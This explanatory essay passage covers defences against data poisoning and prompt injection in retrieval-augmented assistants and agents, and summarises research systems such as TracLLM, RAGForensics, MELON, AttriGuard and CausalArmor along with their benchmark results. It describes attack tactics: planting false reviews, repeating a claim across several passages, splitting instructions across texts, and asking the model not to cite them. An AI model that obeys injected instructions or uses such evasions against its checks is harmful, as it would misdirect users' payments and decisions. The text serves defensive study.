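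Reversal is also the better test when an opinion comes with relevant facts. Suppose a buyer says that the clinic is short of money and that she would prefer the cheaper refrigerator. Deleting the whole message might change the recommendation for a good reason, because it also removes the information about the budget. Keeping that information and reversing only the preference shows whether the assistant is responding to the clinic's needs or to the buyer's wishes.

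## Whether the audits catch planted documents and injected instructions

An auditor can find a buyer's opinion in her message and reverse it, but the passages an assistant retrieves can come from anyone, including people who wrote them to steer its answer.

*Data poisoning* of a document store means adding or editing texts so that the assistant gives the answer an attacker wants. For example, a dealer might add a false review of the cheaper refrigerator to the collection that the clinic's assistant searches. The attack works only if the search component retrieves the review for the clinic's question and the model bases its answer on it.

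*Prompt injection* uses instructions instead of false claims. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which the model finds an instruction in a web page, an email or a tool's output and follows it instead of treating it as passive evidence. Agents are the main concern because they can send messages or move money.

### A single planted passage

Someone who plants a single passage usually wants an answer the model wouldn't otherwise give. If the attack works, the passage is load-bearing, and removing it should restore the original answer. The attacker can't easily hide this dependence without weakening the attack.

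In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for their tracing system. The system will find every planted text if it returns at least as many texts as the attacker planted, and if either each planted text is enough to produce the answer by itself or the answer needs all of them together. The proof assumes that nothing else, including the model's memory, can produce the answer. If a planted passage repeats a misconception the model learned in training, removing the passage may not change the answer. Trinh and colleagues found that TracLLM's rankings, like those of three other methods, shifted once a model had learned some of the passages.

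### Several passages that agree

An attacker can also plant five passages that make the same claim. Removing one leaves four, so a leave-one-out test can miss all five. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, first by inserting an instruction at five random places in long documents, then by adding five false passages per question to a document store. Each method returned the five texts it ranked as most responsible for the wrong answer. The table shows results for one dataset from each test.

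| Method | Passages with injected text found | Time per answer | False passages found | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 13% | 192 s | 24% | 33 s |
| ContextCite (500 runs) | 60% | 411 s | 83% | 180 s |
| Each text alone | 77% | 4 s | 87% | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 77% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |

The 77% figure is close to the maximum possible. An instruction can span two passages, so there were often more than five passages with injected text to find. Of the passages TracLLM returned, 94% contained such text.

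TracLLM searches the context in stages:

1. Divide the context into groups of neighbouring texts until there are more groups than the number of texts to return, K.
2. Score each group by its contribution to the answer.
3. Keep the K highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and score again, until every group contains one text.

With 200 texts and K set to 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and takes at most six rounds of no more than ten groups each.

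Each text's score is the highest it gets from three methods: leave-one-out, showing the model that text alone, and a modified Shapley value. When any one of five passages is enough for the answer, a passage contributes only if it comes before the other four. This happens in a fifth of all possible orders, so its ordinary Shapley value is 1/5. Wang and colleagues average only the top fifth of a text's contributions, which raises the value to about 1. In one test with five false passages, this change raised the share of them found by the Shapley version of TracLLM from 78% to 90%.

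The simplest method in the table, showing the model each text alone, does surprisingly well, nearly matching TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. It does well because copies of a text can't mask its effect when it is tested alone. TracLLM is better when the attack needs two texts together, such as when one passage refers to a phrase that another defines. With GPT-4o-mini, TracLLM found 95% of such injected texts and 91% of such false passages, compared with 14% and 36% for the simpler method.

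TracLLM also works when there are more planted texts than it returns in one search. The operator removes the top five, checks whether the answer has changed, and repeats the search if it hasn't. With ten injected instructions, this took 2.1 runs on average and lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

TracLLM always returns K texts, so it returns harmless ones when fewer than K are malicious. When Wang and colleagues planted one false passage and set K to five, TracLLM found the passage 92% of the time, but 82% of the texts it returned were harmless. Deleting all five would usually stop the attack but would also remove about four legitimate passages.

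Asking a model which passages it used is much faster but easier to defeat. GPT-4o identified 78 to 88% of the false passages, depending on the dataset. When the passages included a request not to cite them, it identified 37 to 55%.

### Working back from a reported error

The planted texts may also lie outside the context, ready for the search component to retrieve once somebody deletes the first few. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address this with a system called RAGForensics:

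1. A user reports a wrong answer, and the system records it with the question.
2. The search component retrieves the five most relevant texts for that question.
3. A language model judges whether each text tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
4. The system removes the texts that the model flags and retrieves again, until it has five that the model considers harmless.

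Zhang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of attack and three datasets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4 to 99.6% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. On one dataset, performance stayed about the same when they raised the number of planted texts per question from 5 to 40.

Redundancy doesn't affect RAGForensics, because the judge evaluates each text separately. But the judge flags any text that supports the reported answer, whether or not the assistant depended on it. It also doesn't check whether the answer is true, so somebody who reported a correct answer as wrong could cause the system to delete accurate documents.

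After the removals, the system asks the question again. If the wrong answer persists, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model and not to an attack. An error that disappears doesn't prove an attack, because removing a legitimate document with a misprint would have the same effect. The method can't trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer instead of a particular one, because the reported answer is then too weak a clue to which texts caused it.

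### Tracing an answer to a phrase

If someone has altered one figure in an otherwise accurate product sheet, deleting the whole sheet discards useful information. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, therefore try to locate the planted words. Their system, RAGCharacter, records the passages, the prompt and the answer during normal use. When somebody or something flags an answer, it replays the recorded prompt with parts of it masked:

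1. Find the wrong answer's words in the highest-ranked passage that contains them, mask them and run the model again. If the wrong answer disappears, stop.
2. Otherwise, mask up to five passages, one at a time, and choose the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Do the same with up to five sentences in that passage, and then, if necessary, with up to twelve shorter phrases.
4. Halve the best candidate repeatedly, keeping the half that matters.
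5. If the wrong answer is still there, leave the mask in place and start again, for up to three rounds.

In Cui and Liu's example, a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another mentions Sydney as the largest city but not the capital, and a third falsely calls Sydney the capital. A text search for "Sydney" could stop at the second passage, while masking shows that the third is responsible. The third passage gives the false answer in two sentences, so masking one might not be enough. The repeated rounds handle this because each keeps the earlier masks.

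Cui and Liu measured the overlap between the located text and the planted text with a character-level F1 score. The average over six models ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across five attacks on one dataset and from 0.69 to 0.96 on another. Methods that return whole passages scored at most 0.34, but F1 penalizes the extra text they return by design. Versions of these methods adapted to return short spans reached 0.82 on the attack where they did best.

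These scores are weaker evidence about masking than they seem. RAGCharacter produces two spans, one by masking and one mainly by searching the passage for the wrong answer's words. Cui and Liu grade the second. They also run the tracer only when the model's answer matches a planted one, which makes a text search likely to succeed. To show how much masking contributes, they would need to grade the span found by masking.

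That condition also excludes many attacks. On the harder dataset, the model Gemma gave a traceable planted answer to only 51 to 69% of the attacked questions, and for most of the rest its answers matched no planted text. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88 to 97% of the time across both datasets.

### Rerunning an agent

If an agent's next action is a bank transfer, its operator needs to detect an attack before the transfer rather than wait for a complaint. Several defences therefore rerun the agent before it acts. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text the agent has retrieved but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarizing that text and carrying out any instructions in it. If the agent makes the same tool call as before, the retrieved text alone was enough to cause it, and the system reports an attack.

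With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, MELON lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.1% to 0.2%. It roughly doubled the number of model calls. On tasks without an attack, the agent's completion rate fell from 80% to 68%, and 9.3% of tasks triggered a false alarm. In all nine false alarms, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. MELON checks only tool calls, so it can miss an injected instruction that makes the agent recommend an expensive purchase in its reply. Such text-only attacks made up 73% of the 66 successful attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined.

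*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and weakens the retrieved text. A helper model rewrites the text so that it reports instructions without giving them. For instance, an order to send a report becomes a remark that the text calls for sending it. The agent then chooses its next step again with the same history of actions. If it does not make an equivalent tool call, the system blocks the original one. Rewriting the text rather than deleting it preserves information that the task may need.

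On the same benchmark, AttriGuard stopped every attack that used a fixed template, but it required about twice the tokens and three times the waiting time. With the defence, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 60% to 54% for Llama 3.3 but rose for Gemini 2.5.

Fixed templates are a weak test because real attackers can adapt. He and colleagues also gave an automated attacker a description of each defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. With Gemini 2.5, the attacker defeated MELON on 82% of tasks and AttriGuard on 7%. With Llama 3.3, it defeated AttriGuard on 10%. He and colleagues designed AttriGuard and used a stricter setting for this test, so an outside team might find more weaknesses.

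*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) applies a leave-one-out test only when the agent is about to take a risky action. A smaller model measures how much less probable the action becomes when the user's request, or any one piece of retrieved text, is removed. If removing a piece of text lowers the probability more than removing the request does, another model deletes the instructions from that text and the agent tries again. In simulated shop conversations with an adaptive attacker, this lowered the attack success rate against an agent using Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 71%, and the agent took 38% longer.

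Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread an instruction across several pieces of text to lower each piece's score. Repeating the whole instruction should cause a similar problem, so the defence would need to score the retrieved texts as a group.

### Why most flags would be false

TracLLM, RAGForensics and RAGCharacter start with an answer that somebody already considers wrong. The clinic has no such warning. It could audit every recommendation and flag those that depend on a single source, but this would also flag many recommendations that nobody has tampered with.

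An illustrative calculation with invented rates shows the problem. Suppose attackers have manipulated 1% of answers, the audit flags 90% of these, and 30% of honest answers also depend on one source. For 10,000 answers, the result is:

| | Answers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 2,970 | 6,930 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,060 | 6,940 |

Only 90 of the 3,060 flags are true, so a flagged answer has a 2.9% chance of having been manipulated, compared with 1% for all answers and 0.14% for unflagged ones. Catching all 100 manipulated answers would raise the share of true flags only to 3.3%. For half the flags to be true, the audit could flag no more than about 0.9% of honest answers.

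The assumed 30% may be too low, since Yuan and colleagues found no second copy of the required facts for about four in five questions about long documents. MELON's narrower test does better, with a false alarm rate of 9.3%. But if 1% of tasks were attacked, only about one in ten of its flags would be correct, even if it caught every attack.

### What to check after a flag

The clinic should first find out who wrote the flagged sentence, who could have changed it, and whether that person gains from the recommendation. Planted text isn't always malicious, and text can do harm without having been planted. In 2024, for example, Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the context included an old Reddit joke. Wang and colleagues use the case to show what tracing can find, though a reader still has to recognize that the text is a joke.

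The clinic can also look for independent corroboration. In the invented example, suppose a separate, reliable source confirms the key claim behind 90% of the flagged honest answers and 10% of the flagged manipulated ones. Setting aside the confirmed answers leaves 297 honest and 81 manipulated answers, so 21% of the remaining flags are true. The sources must be independent, because a simple count of agreeing sources would accept five planted reviews, or five honest reviews that all copied the same wrong figure from the manufacturer.

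When the assistant can act, the clinic also has to decide what each text may influence. A product sheet is a proper source for a cooling time, but it should not determine where the clinic sends its payment. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob otherwise. The choice between Alice and Bob should depend on the page. But if the agent emails Carol because of an instruction on the page, the page has influenced a choice the user did not leave open. A dependency score can be equally high in both cases, so the audit needs a separate record of what the user authorized.

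Such a record doesn't help if the user hands over the whole decision, as in "Complete the to-do list in this file". An attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item, and the agent will depend on it just as it depends on the legitimate ones. He et al. exclude these cases from AttriGuard's aims, while Zhu et al. argue that MELON is right to flag them because nobody has verified the instructions. Kim et al. recommend limiting what an agent's tools can do and asking the user to confirm high-risk actions. These measures would protect the user even when the agent's dependence on the added item looks normal.
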